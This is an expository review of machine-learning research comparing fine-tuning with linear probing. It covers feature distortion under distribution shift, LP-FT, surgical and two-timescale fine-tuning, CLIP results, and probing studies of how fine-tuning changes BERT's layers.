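| Dataset | Movement, familiar pictures | Movement, unfamiliar pictures | Lead of linear probing on unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 4.4 points |
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 2.5 points |
| DomainNet | 2.08 | 1.60 | 24.2 points |
| Satellite images | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 4.6 points |

The networks differ between rows, so the distances are comparable only within a row. For the satellite data, the features of unfamiliar images moved further than those of familiar images, the opposite of the prediction, and fine-tuning did worse than linear probing by about as much as on Living-17.

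Average distance counts a harmless change, such as a rotation that the task head can follow, the same as a damaging one. A more direct test would be to freeze the fine-tuned network and train a new task head on OOD pictures. If that task head did well, the features would still hold the necessary information, and the problem would be the mismatch that the theory describes. Kirichenko and colleagues did something close to this in 2022 for networks that had come to rely on misleading cues. According to *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023), retraining only the classifier on a small reweighted dataset let those networks use the features that mattered. This suggests that fine-tuned networks can hold good features that their task heads misuse, though the problem in those networks was reliance on shortcuts, not distortion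 as such.

### The conditions behind the result

The theory covers cases where the features are good, the shift is large, the task head is poorly initialized and the layers are linear. Kumar and colleagues tested the first two conditions by breaking them. They first replaced the Living-17 network with an older one, pretrained with MoCo-v1, which scored 10% worse on ImageNet. Both methods did worse, but fine-tuning was now more accurate than linear probing on unfamiliar animals (71% to 66%) as well as familiar ones (96% to 92%). The CIFAR-10.1 result tests the second condition, since the shift there is small, and fine-tuning was more accurate by almost ten points.

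The pattern also held for models other than MoCo-v2. On Living-17, linear probing was more accurate than fine-tuning on unfamiliar animals, at 78.6% versus 67.3% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 87.6% versus 81.5% with CLIP's vision transformer. On familiar animals, the two methods were within 0.3 percentage points of each other with both models.

The condition of "good features" is hard to apply, however. In the theorem, ε is the distance to ideal features, which nobody knows for a real network. Researchers instead judge features by accuracy, often that of a linear probe, which is nearly circular when the question is whether a linear probe will do well. The network tested on Living-17 had also seen the unfamiliar species during pretraining, without labels, because the dataset consists of ImageNet pictures, so these animals were new only to the fine-tuning run. Good features in this sense come from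 pretraining that covers the later test data.

The condition on the task head holds in ordinary practice, but how well the head fits may not be the only thing that matters. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) argues that the size of the head's weights also affects how far the features move. When the weights are large, a small change in the features is enough to change the output a lot.

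In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) analyse a network with one nonlinear layer. The target function has m + 1 features. Pretraining has already found m of them, and fine-tuning must find the last from few examples. A linear probe cannot learn the new feature because it does not change the layer that would hold it. Training both layers at the same speed can alter the old features considerably and make the network generalize worse. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the network keeps the old features and learns the new one if the output layer adapts much faster than the layer below it.

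Their training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so altered features can also do harm on familiar data when examples are scarce, not only on OOD data. Their result also shows a limit of the linear theory, which assumes that the ideal features for the new task are close to the pretrained ones, so preserving them is always a good policy. When the new task needs a feature that pretraining never produced, a frozen network cannot learn it.

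### Later experiments

Trivedi and colleagues repeated three of the ten comparisons' training tasks with the same kinds of pretrained network.

| Adapted to | Fine-tuning, familiar | Linear probing, familiar | Fine-tuning, unfamiliar | Linear probing, unfamiliar | CKA after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 76.1 | 89.1 | 45.2 | 80.1 | 0.61 |
| Living-17 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 71.7 | 81.2 | 0.78 |
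| CIFAR-10 (two unfamiliar test sets) | 95.4 | 91.4 | 89.6 and 85.5 | 81.9 and 81.9 | 0.68 |

Linear probing again did better than fine-tuning on sketches and on Living-17, by wider margins than before. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning did better on both unfamiliar sets, STL and CIFAR-10.1, so the original STL result did not replicate. The amount a network changed also did not predict whether fine-tuning would do worse. The last column compares each fine-tuned network with its pretrained version. The CIFAR-10 network changed more than the Living-17 network, yet fine-tuning did better there. However, the column uses only familiar pictures, so it cannot show whether familiar and unfamiliar features became less alike.

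Trivedi and colleagues explain the sketch results differently. The fine-tuned network fitted its training sketches closely but did badly on new ones, which suggests that it had learned shortcuts, simple cues that work on the training set. Neural networks are known to favor simple features such as textures and backgrounds. Shortcuts and distortion could both contribute, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish them. The researchers also tested other aspects of reliability, and neither method was best on all of them. On CIFAR-10 with deliberately damaged pictures, for instance, fine-tuning scored 74.3% and linear probing 69.1%.

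In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) studied how often the weakness of fine-tuning appears in practice, using more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks and 172 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Fine-tuning the whole network was better on most tasks when all the training data was used. With only ten examples per class, training just the task head helped on 40% of tasks. Across networks, higher accuracy on familiar data was never systematically associated with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data.

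This result is consistent with the theorem. All the networks in the large study were pretrained on ImageNet, and many of the tasks, such as recognising sketches or reading satellite images, are very different from ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues expected ImageNet features to be too poor for DomainNet, so they used CLIP instead. But the study shows that the conditions for distortion are less common than the ten-dataset average might suggest. For an engineer with an ordinary ImageNet network and plenty of labelled data, fine-tuning is still probably the better choice.

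Fine-tuning can again do worse than a linear probe when the pretrained features suit a narrow field. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares the two methods on networks pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Fine-tuning did worse than a probe on a frozen network in 28 of 109 conditions, and the results varied by network. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average, and on one dataset its accuracy fell from 53.6 to 34.0. CBraMod gained accuracy in 19 of 25 conditions, by 5.9 points on average. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion. That is plausible for small datasets, but its evidence is accuracy scores, which would also fall if the network had overfitted.

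### A direct challenge from CLIP

The most serious objection comes from *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024), which again measured how far fine-tuning moves features, this time in three CLIP vision transformers on DomainNet and ImageNet. The features of unfamiliar images moved about as far as those of familiar ones on ImageNet, and further on DomainNet, where the shift is large.

Nam and colleagues' accuracy scores also conflict with Kumar and colleagues' earlier ones. The table compares both teams' results for the same CLIP network, adapted to ImageNet over ten passes through the data. Kumar and colleagues started fine-tuning from a random task head, and Nam and colleagues started from one set to all zeros. The theorem treats these two starting points as equally bad.

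| Test set | Fine-tuning, Kumar | Linear probing, Kumar | Fine-tuning, Nam | Linear probing, Nam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 81.7 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 78.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 64.2 | 63.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 44.3 |

Averaged over the four unfamiliar sets, linear probing beat fine-tuning by ten points in the earlier experiment but trailed it by about one point in the later one. In the later experiments, fine-tuning with the head initialized to zero had a higher out-of-distribution average than linear probing for all three networks on both collections, and it led by 5 to 7 points on DomainNet. Linear probing kept a clear lead only on ImageNet-A.

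Some of the difference probably comes from how aggressively each team trained its models. Nam and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while Kumar and colleagues tried rates from 0.0001 to 0.001, though these rates are comparable only if both teams used the same kind of optimizer. In their own experiments, Nam and colleagues found that higher rates and longer training both lowered accuracy on unfamiliar data. The linear theory can't explain the effect of the learning rate, because in that theory, with small enough steps, training ends at the same point whatever the rate. Nam and colleagues' probes also scored 7 points lower on ImageNet-R than Kumar and colleagues' probes, and nothing in the two descriptions obviously explains why.

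Nam and colleagues dispute the mechanism but accept that fine-tuning can raise accuracy on familiar data while lowering it on unfamiliar data. CLIP can classify pictures without further training if its task head is built from its own text network, using the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a dog". This classifier scored 68.2% on ImageNet and averaged 59.3% on the four unfamiliar sets. Fine-tuning from the same task head raised the ImageNet score to 82.8% but lowered the average on the unfamiliar sets to 57.1%.

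One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the link between CLIP's image and text networks. To measure this, researchers took the dot products of a picture's features with the vectors of 10,000 random text strings, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the squared changes. Across several training methods, a larger change went with a larger relative drop in performance on unfamiliar data. But this quantity is also a measure of feature change, limited to the directions the text vectors pick out. The result counts against the claim that fine-tuning moves the features of familiar data more than those of unfamiliar data, but it fits the broader idea that fine-tuning moves features away from the ones a good task head works with.

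The task head's starting point also mattered in these experiments. In all six comparisons, fine-tuning from the text-based task head did better on unfamiliar data than fine-tuning from zeros, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. This agrees with the role of φ in the theorem. A task head trained by linear probing should have helped for the same reason, but it was a worse starting point than zeros.

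## Does training the task head first prevent feature distortion?

Kumar and colleagues reported that linear probing produces a good starting task head for fine-tuning. Their method, LP-FT, trains a linear task head on frozen features and then fine-tunes the whole network from that head. Others had already used this procedure as a rule of thumb, but not to improve accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Two years later, in CLIP experiments by Nam and colleagues, linear probing produced a poor starting task head.

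In the worked example with one training point, a task head that already fitted the point left no error, so the features did not change. When the pretrained features are imperfect, some error remains after linear probing, but less than with a random task head, so the features should still change less.

Kumar and colleagues' proof for linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) covers only perfect pretrained features, where the fine-tuning stage changes nothing and the OOD error stays at zero. Linear probing alone also reaches zero error in this case, so the proof does not show that fine-tuning afterwards helps. For imperfect features, they could not find an upper bound on the error of LP-FT.

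### Accuracy and feature movement

The evidence for imperfect features comes from the same image tests on which they had compared fine-tuning with linear probing.

| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

LP-FT had the best score on five of the six familiar datasets. The exception was the satellite images, where it scored 51.8% and fine-tuning scored 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues report that it matched or beat both other methods on all ten unfamiliar test sets. They count Entity-30 as a match because LP-FT's 62.3% was within the margin of error of linear probing's 63.2%.

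More than half of LP-FT's average lead over linear probing comes from STL and CIFAR-10.1, where it led by 5.6 and 10.8 points. The two methods were within about a point on Entity-30, Living-17, the sketches and the satellite images. With CLIP networks on Living-17, LP-FT was slightly less accurate than linear probing on unfamiliar animals, with 77.0% against 78.6% for the ResNet-50 and 86.1% against 87.6% for the vision transformer. It still did much better than fine-tuning.

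Higher accuracy on familiar data often brings higher accuracy on unfamiliar data, so LP-FT might simply have trained a better classifier. To check, Kumar and colleagues compared an LP-FT network and a fine-tuned network from earlier in training, when both scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10. On STL, the LP-FT network scored 90.2% and the fine-tuned one 81.8%.

They also measured how far the features of familiar pictures moved.

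| Dataset | Movement, fine-tuning | Movement, LP-FT | Gain of LP-FT over fine-tuning on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0011 | 4.8 points |
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0003 | 1.6 points |
| DomainNet | 2.08 | 0.0019 | 25.2 points |
| Satellite images | 0.0487 | 0.0057 | 4.8 points |

On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of both familiar and unfamiliar animals a little under 20 times as far as LP-FT did. The results on all four datasets are consistent with the prediction that fitting the task head first protects the features. But larger reductions in movement did not always bring larger gains in accuracy. On Entity-30 the movement fell about a hundredfold and accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while on the satellite images the movement fell about ninefold and accuracy rose by 4.8 points.

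Some of LP-FT's benefit on ImageNet may come from lower learning rates. For its second stage, Kumar and colleagues tried rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001, a tenth of those they tried for ordinary fine-tuning. Nam and colleagues later found that lower rates alone raise the accuracy of fine-tuned CLIP networks on unfamiliar data. This could help explain why LP-FT looked so much better in the earlier experiments, but it can't explain why LP-FT did worse than starting from zeros in the later ones.

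### The size of the task head's weights

A task head can also protect features because its weights are large. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato treat the network as if its output were a linear function of its weights close to the starting point. After one pass through the data, the features φ of an input x have changed by

φ(x) − φ₀(x) = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

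Here η is the learning rate, V₀ is the starting task head, and δᵢ is the gap between the correct label of training example i and the predicted probabilities. Θ measures how strongly a training step on xᵢ affects the features of x. Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that a good task head makes δᵢ small.

The size of V₀ has a different effect. If the task head's weights are ten times larger, a gradient step with the same learning rate moves the features ten times as far but changes the output a hundred times as much, because the output multiplies the features by V₀ again. The network can therefore fit the data with a tenth of the feature movement.

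Linear probing makes the task head's weights much larger. Tomihari and Sato used RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pretraining, on 13 text classification datasets. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the norm of the task head's weights was 0.78 at the start, 31.0 after linear probing, and still 0.78 after ordinary fine-tuning. The usual classification loss keeps falling as a mostly correct classifier becomes more confident, and linear probing can increase confidence only by changing the task head.

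Tomihari and Sato rescaled the task head's weights just before fine-tuning to separate the effect of their size from that of the head's accuracy. Larger weights almost always led to smaller feature changes, whether the head was random or probed. At the same weight size, the features still changed less with the probed head, so accuracy also mattered.

Large weights can also make a network overconfident. On RTE, the worst gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for ordinary fine-tuning, though the average gap was about 21 to 22 points for both. Dividing the outputs by a constant, chosen on held-out data, reduced the worst gap to 14 points for LP-FT and 26 for fine-tuning.

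### Choosing which layers to train

LP-FT is a simple case of gradual unfreezing, which trains only the top of the network at first and then unfreezes lower layers step by step. Another common recipe gives lower layers smaller learning rates so that they change less. Papers on fine-tuning usually credit both recipes to Howard and Ruder's 2018 work on text classification. Both recipes fit Yosinski and colleagues' finding that lower layers are more general, and both rest on the assumption that the top of the network should adapt first.

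Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that this order is sometimes wrong. They trained a network on a large dataset, then adapted it to a small labelled sample from a different source by changing only one block of layers. Kumar and colleagues had a harder problem because they had no labelled examples from the unfamiliar source.

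The best block to train depended on how the data had changed. For images with blur, noise or similar damage, training only the first block worked best, and on damaged CIFAR-10 images it beat full fine-tuning by almost 3 points on average. A middle block was best when the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of animal or object. The last layer was best when the images were similar but their relation to the labels had changed, as in a test that reversed the numbering of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

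The small linear network from the distortion theorem shows why. Suppose v = 1 and B = (1, 1), so the network correctly computes x₁ + x₂. A faulty sensor then halves x₁, so the correct answer for the new readings is 2x₁ + x₂. The only new training point is (1, 0), with label 2.

| What can change | Final v | Final B | Answer on (0, 1), correct value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |
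| Both layers | 1.41 | (1.41, 1) | 1.41 |
| Task head only | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |

All three fit the training point, but only the first layer can correct x₁ without affecting x₂. LP-FT gives the same answer as the last row because linear probing leaves no training error for fine-tuning to correct. Training the task head first therefore protects the features even when they need to change. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, in two-layer networks, training only the first layer can learn a few new input directions from very few examples, whereas full fine-tuning also changes the last layer and so loses accuracy elsewhere.

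They also tested a CLIP vision transformer on two natural shifts, tissue images from different hospitals and satellite images from different regions.

| Layers trained | Tissue images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding (the first layer) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that hospitals differ mainly in lighting, which the earliest layer can correct, while regions differ mainly in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers represent. This explanation is plausible, but they matched the shifts to layers partly by intuition. Comparing the best of several blocks with a single baseline also favors surgical fine-tuning. They tried two rules that chose layers automatically from the gradients, but neither beat choosing by hand. Surgical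 fine-tuning's advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the sample grew.

Full fine-tuning failed most severely when the network adapted continuously to unlabeled test images. On corrupted ImageNet images, updating only the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% without adaptation to 49.0%, while updating all the layers lowered it to 1.8%. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline under full fine-tuning to distortion of the pretrained features.

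### When pretraining lacked a feature

Boursier and Flammarion object to LP-FT for a different reason. In their model, the correct answer is the sum of m + 1 features, each a unit that computes max(0, w·x) from an input x of d random numbers. Pretraining has found all but one of these features, and fine-tuning has to turn a spare unit, with tiny weights in a random direction, into the missing one.

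None of the units ever gives a negative output, so without the missing one the network's answers are too low on average. Linear probing makes up some of the shortfall by raising the output weights of the units it already has. If the features are at right angles, data are unlimited and one ignores the spare unit, the formulas in their proof give each known unit an output weight of

1 + 1/(m + π − 1)

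instead of the correct value of 1. With m = 20 this is about 1.045, and it reduces the average squared error only from 0.50 to 0.36. The task head has adapted to the gap in the features, but a large error remains. When the second stage begins, that error changes all the features at once. As the spare unit learns its role, the output weights also have to return to 1, and the hidden weights shift with them. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT only delays distortion.

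They tested this with 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. LP-FT reached its lowest test loss after 160 passes through the data, before it had learned the new feature. It later learned that feature to some extent, while its test loss rose. The old features still had a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with their original directions, but even that small change harmed predictions.

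Boursier and Flammarion measured distortion by retraining the output weights on the original task and recording the remaining error, so changes that new output weights could undo did not count. By this measure, LP-FT distorted features about as much as full fine-tuning.

Their alternative, two-timescale training, trains the output weights much faster than the hidden ones. In the limiting case they analyse, the output weights are always optimal for the current features. The length of each unit's hidden weight vector then stays constant, and its direction turns at a speed proportional to 1/length². In the experiment, the spare unit's weights were about 1,000 times smaller than the others, so this factor was about a million times larger. The spare unit can therefore turn toward the missing feature while the others hardly move.

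They used a learning rate of 0.01 for the output layer and 0.00001 for the hidden layer. The network learned the new feature with almost no distortion, but took many more passes through the data than LP-FT to reach its best result. A penalty on moving the hidden weights also worked well. Kumar and colleagues had tried a smaller gap between learning rates on Living-17, with the task head's rate ten times higher. This raised accuracy on animals not in the fine-tuning data from 77.7% to 80.4%, but LP-FT reached 82.6%. That test provides little evidence about missing features, since the network had already seen those animals in pretraining.

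Boursier and Flammarion prove that two-timescale training finds the missing feature with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≥ C(d + ln(1/δ))

for some constant C. The number of features already learned, m, does not appear. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to m × d. In the experiment, a network starting from scratch would have to determine 21 × 500 = 10,500 hidden weights from 4,000 examples, whereas the pretrained one had only 500 left to find. A randomly started network did fit the training data, but its test loss was much higher.

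The theorem also requires d to be at least proportional to m². The spare unit's random starting direction overlaps with the known features by about √(m/d), and the proof requires this overlap to be at most about 1/√m. Otherwise the unit may settle on a wrong solution. With 1,000 known features, the input would need about a million dimensions, and the number of examples would have to grow with the dimension.

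The proof also assumes a two-layer network, normally distributed inputs, orthogonal features, exactly one new feature and perfect copies of the old ones. The spare unit must be vanishingly small, and the output weights must learn infinitely fast.

Boursier and Flammarion relaxed some of these conditions by pretraining a network of 100 units in the ordinary way, then fine-tuning it on a task that combined ten of its 20 features with a new one. This took more examples and more training than the idealized case. Two-timescale training again learned the new feature with little distortion. LP-FT still damaged the old features, but less than full fine-tuning did, whereas in the idealized experiment this advantage had disappeared.

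## What did fine-tuning change inside BERT?

Boursier and Flammarion could check exactly which features their networks kept because they had put the features there. Nobody has a list of BERT's features, so researchers tested for known linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and grammatical relations, and measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer's activations.

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on three tasks. In MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs, the network predicts whether one sentence follows from the other. In SQuAD, which has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, it marks the words that answer the question. In dependency parsing, it predicts the tree of grammatical links in a sentence, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Parsing served as a contrast because earlier work suggested that pretrained BERT already encoded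 much of the information needed for parsing.

### Linguistic properties before and after

The researchers froze each fine-tuned network and trained diagnostic probes to predict eight linguistic properties from its activations. The table shows six of them. The first column of numbers gives the probe's score out of 100 on pretrained BERT, and the others give the change in score after fine-tuning.

| Property | Pretrained BERT | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
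|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.53 | −13.61 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Phrase types (constituents) | 84.35 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Grammatical links | 95.45 | −18.19 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.87 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Coreference (which words refer to the same thing) | 95.72 | −6.15 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
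| Relations between things named | 79.50 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Only one of the 24 changes in the full set was larger than three points. It was the gain in labelling phrases after fine-tuning on parsing, a task that also depends on sentence structure. Random weights lowered scores by 6 to 41 points.

Fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained network varied by about 0.7 points, so many of the changes in the table could be noise. The larger losses probably are not, and they look more substantial against a stricter baseline. A probe that reads only BERT's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, scores 13.57 points below the full network on semantic roles. Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered the full network's score by 2.90 points, about a fifth of what the layers above the embeddings had added. Coreference lost a similar fraction after fine-tuning on parsing. Merchant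 and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting of linguistic knowledge. Their scores support this but also show some partial losses.

They also used a structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019 to test whether a layer's geometry mirrors the sentence's grammatical tree. The probe learns a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

approximates the number of links between words i and j in the tree, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for the two words. After fine-tuning on parsing, the probe did better from about layer 5. After MNLI and SQuAD it did slightly worse, mainly in the final layer.

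Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, applied the same kind of probe to layer 7 of BERT while they fine-tuned it on six types of task. They say their experiments do not confirm Merchant and colleagues' conclusion. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging made the probe much worse at recovering trees. They explain that nearby words usually determine a word's part of speech, so the network has little need for the whole tree. When they fine-tuned on semantic roles, the share of tree links the probe recovered fell by about 12 points almost at once, but the probe still ranked the distances between words about as well as before.

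The two studies disagree less than this suggests. Both found that probe results improved after fine-tuning on parsing and got slightly worse after SQuAD. They differ mostly in how large a loss they call forgetting and in their choice of tasks, since Merchant and colleagues did not test tagging. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) supports the finding that fine-tuning on tagging causes a loss. Tagging made a word's semantic class harder to recover from BERT's upper layers, while fine-tuning on paraphrases made it slightly easier.

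### Which layers changed

Probes can miss changes unrelated to the property tested, so Merchant and colleagues also used RSA to compare each layer before and after fine-tuning. They then ran two experiments on function. In the first, they froze the lowest layers at their pretrained values and fine-tuned the rest. In the second, they discarded the top layers and fine-tuned what remained.

| Task | RSA against pretrained BERT | Freezing the lowest layers | Layers needed after discarding the top |
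|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer | No real loss until the last two layers were frozen too | 3 |
| SQuAD | Similar through layer 7, then a steep fall | Clear loss when three or fewer layers could change | 5 |
| Parsing | Falls from layer 4 or 5 | Loss sets in sooner than for the other two | More than for the other two |

In the freezing experiments, the upper layers kept their pretrained weights, which already fitted the layers below them. This avoided the broken co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues found in image networks, so the results are fairly direct evidence that BERT can learn MNLI well with its lower ten layers unchanged.

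Fine-tuning on MNLI changed mainly the layers near the top of the full network, but this does not show that the task needs those layers in particular, since three layers were enough when there were none above them. Merchant and colleagues suggest that part of the pattern comes from optimization, because the error signal weakens as it passes down from the output and so changes the top layers most. They take the results for three and five layers as a sign that most MNLI and SQuAD examples need only shallow processing.

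Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, found a similar pattern in attention. They fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and compared each attention head's weights before and after. The last two layers changed most on every task except one, judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Depending on the task, fine-tuning made some heads give more weight to nouns, direct objects or negation words. But these weights were negligible compared with those on the special markers BERT adds to its input. The researchers trace this focus on the markers to pretraining.

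Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT from random weights. On QNLI, where the network judges whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 49.5%, compared with 84.4% from pretrained weights. On MNLI it was 61.0%, compared with 78.6%. They take this as evidence that pretrained BERT holds linguistic knowledge useful for the tasks. This is very likely true, but the size of the gap is unreliable because both networks made only three passes through the data. Object detectors trained from random weights also looked much worse than pretrained ones until He and colleagues trained them for longer.

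### Sentences from outside the task

Merchant and colleagues repeated the RSA comparison on the networks fine-tuned on MNLI and SQuAD, giving each one new examples from its own task and random Wikipedia sentences. Fine-tuning had changed the activations much more on the task examples than on the Wikipedia sentences, where the networks still behaved much like pretrained BERT.

SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the result for that network. SQuAD inputs join a question to a passage, and MNLI inputs join two sentences. This pairing probably doesn't explain the trend either, because the trend was similar when the researchers used only the question, or only the first sentence of each MNLI pair. Questions still differ from ordinary Wikipedia sentences, so the form of the input may explain part of the difference on SQuAD.

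Two years later, Kumar and colleagues built their theory of feature distortion around the same pattern and linked it to errors on OOD data. Merchant and colleagues did not measure accuracy on unfamiliar data, and their Wikipedia sentences have no MNLI labels to measure it against. Wikipedia is also an odd choice of unfamiliar data, since BERT had trained on it. Merchant and colleagues could have tested the link by measuring both RSA and accuracy on MNLI's second test set, which is drawn from different kinds of text than the training set. They suggest that a less conservative way of fine-tuning might generalize better, whereas the distortion theory suggests changing the features less.

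High RSA on Wikipedia text also does not mean that BERT can still predict hidden words there. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) reattached the output layers used for this task in pretraining to fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa. The models' predictions on Wikipedia text worsened as fine-tuning went on, more so when they were fine-tuned on movie reviews (SST-2) than on judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned layers with the pretrained ones, starting from the top, they found that the damage came from the last layers.

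The two findings are compatible because rotating the activations doesn't change RSA or CKA scores, but can be enough to make an old output layer give wrong predictions. The tasks also differed, so the networks in the two studies may not have changed by the same amount.

### Frozen BERT against fine-tuned BERT

If fine-tuning mostly preserves what BERT already computes, a frozen BERT might do nearly as well as a fine-tuned one. Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of BERT and of ELMo, an earlier language network that reads text one word at a time. For the frozen versions, they combined the activations of all layers and fed them to a separate model designed for each task, sometimes a sizeable network. This is a much more favorable test of frozen features than linear probing.

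| Task | BERT, frozen | BERT, fine-tuned | ELMo, frozen | ELMo, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 92.2 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 93.0 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 84.6 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 78.1 | 84.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Rating similarity of sentences (STS-B) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 75.5 |

On MNLI, frozen BERT matched fine-tuned BERT exactly. The pretrained features must therefore contain the information the task requires, and a good enough model on top can extract it. Vasconcelos and colleagues later found much the same for frozen image backbones.

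Fine-tuning helped BERT most on paraphrases and sentence similarity. Peters and colleagues attribute this to BERT's pretraining, which included judging whether one sentence followed another. They conclude that fine-tuning works best when the new task resembles the pretraining task, and freezing works best when the two differ a lot. But they acknowledge that BERT and ELMo also differ in architecture. BERT can compare two sentences word by word in every layer, while ELMo needs an extra mechanism to do so. When they fine-tuned ELMo on sentence similarity without that mechanism, its held-out score fell from 80.2 to 38.5. ELMo's poor results may therefore have little to do with what it learned in pretraining. In addition, most of the scores for fine-tuned BERT came from Devlin and colleagues' paper, while Peters and colleagues tuned the frozen versions themselves.

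To see where fine-tuning added information, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict the task's labels. Fine-tuning improved this classifier at every layer. They also estimated the mutual information between activations and labels. For judging single sentences, fine-tuning increased this estimate mostly in the last layers, while for paraphrases the increase built up gradually from the middle layers. The estimate was close to zero for nearly every pretrained layer, but it was probably too low, because the simple classifiers did better on higher pretrained layers, and a classifier can't beat guessing with activations that carry no information about the labels.

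### How groups of examples move apart

Probe and RSA scores don't show how the activations moved. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) examined the geometry directly. Their method divides the activations for a labelled dataset into clusters that each contain only one label and span regions that do not overlap. If each label has a single cluster, a simple linear classifier can separate the labels.

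Fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters. In the smallest BERT tested, which has two layers, part-of-speech tags formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 after, but the accuracy of a probe rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. The probe was a small nonlinear network, which could presumably already handle most of the scattered clusters. On TREC-50, which sorts questions into 50 types, the clusters fell from 399 to 51 and accuracy rose from 68.1% to 84.0%.

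In the 12-layer BERT, the examples for most tasks already formed one cluster per label before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then pushed the clusters further apart, though nothing in the loss explicitly required this. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that wider gaps let more classifiers separate the labels, which should help on new data. They checked this by fine-tuning BERT on one task and testing it on another, which was to classify the function of a preposition such as "for" or "by".

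| Fine-tuned on | Average change in a label's distance to its nearest neighbour | Accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role (a related task) | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part-of-speech tags | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Tagging puts all prepositions into one class, so it makes sense that fine-tuning on it drew the preposition labels together. Accuracy follows distance in all four rows, but that is little evidence for a general rule.

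To compare a layer with its pretrained version, Zhou and Srikumar listed the distances between every pair of clusters before and after fine-tuning and correlated the two lists. If three clusters start at distances 1, 2 and 3 from one another and end at 3, 4 and 8, every pair has moved apart, but the correlation is still 0.94 because the pairs keep the same order from closest to furthest. In BERT, the correlation stayed above 0.5 even for the upper layers. Zhou and Srikumar call this surprisingly high and conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the original structure. A correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence for that, since it means the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

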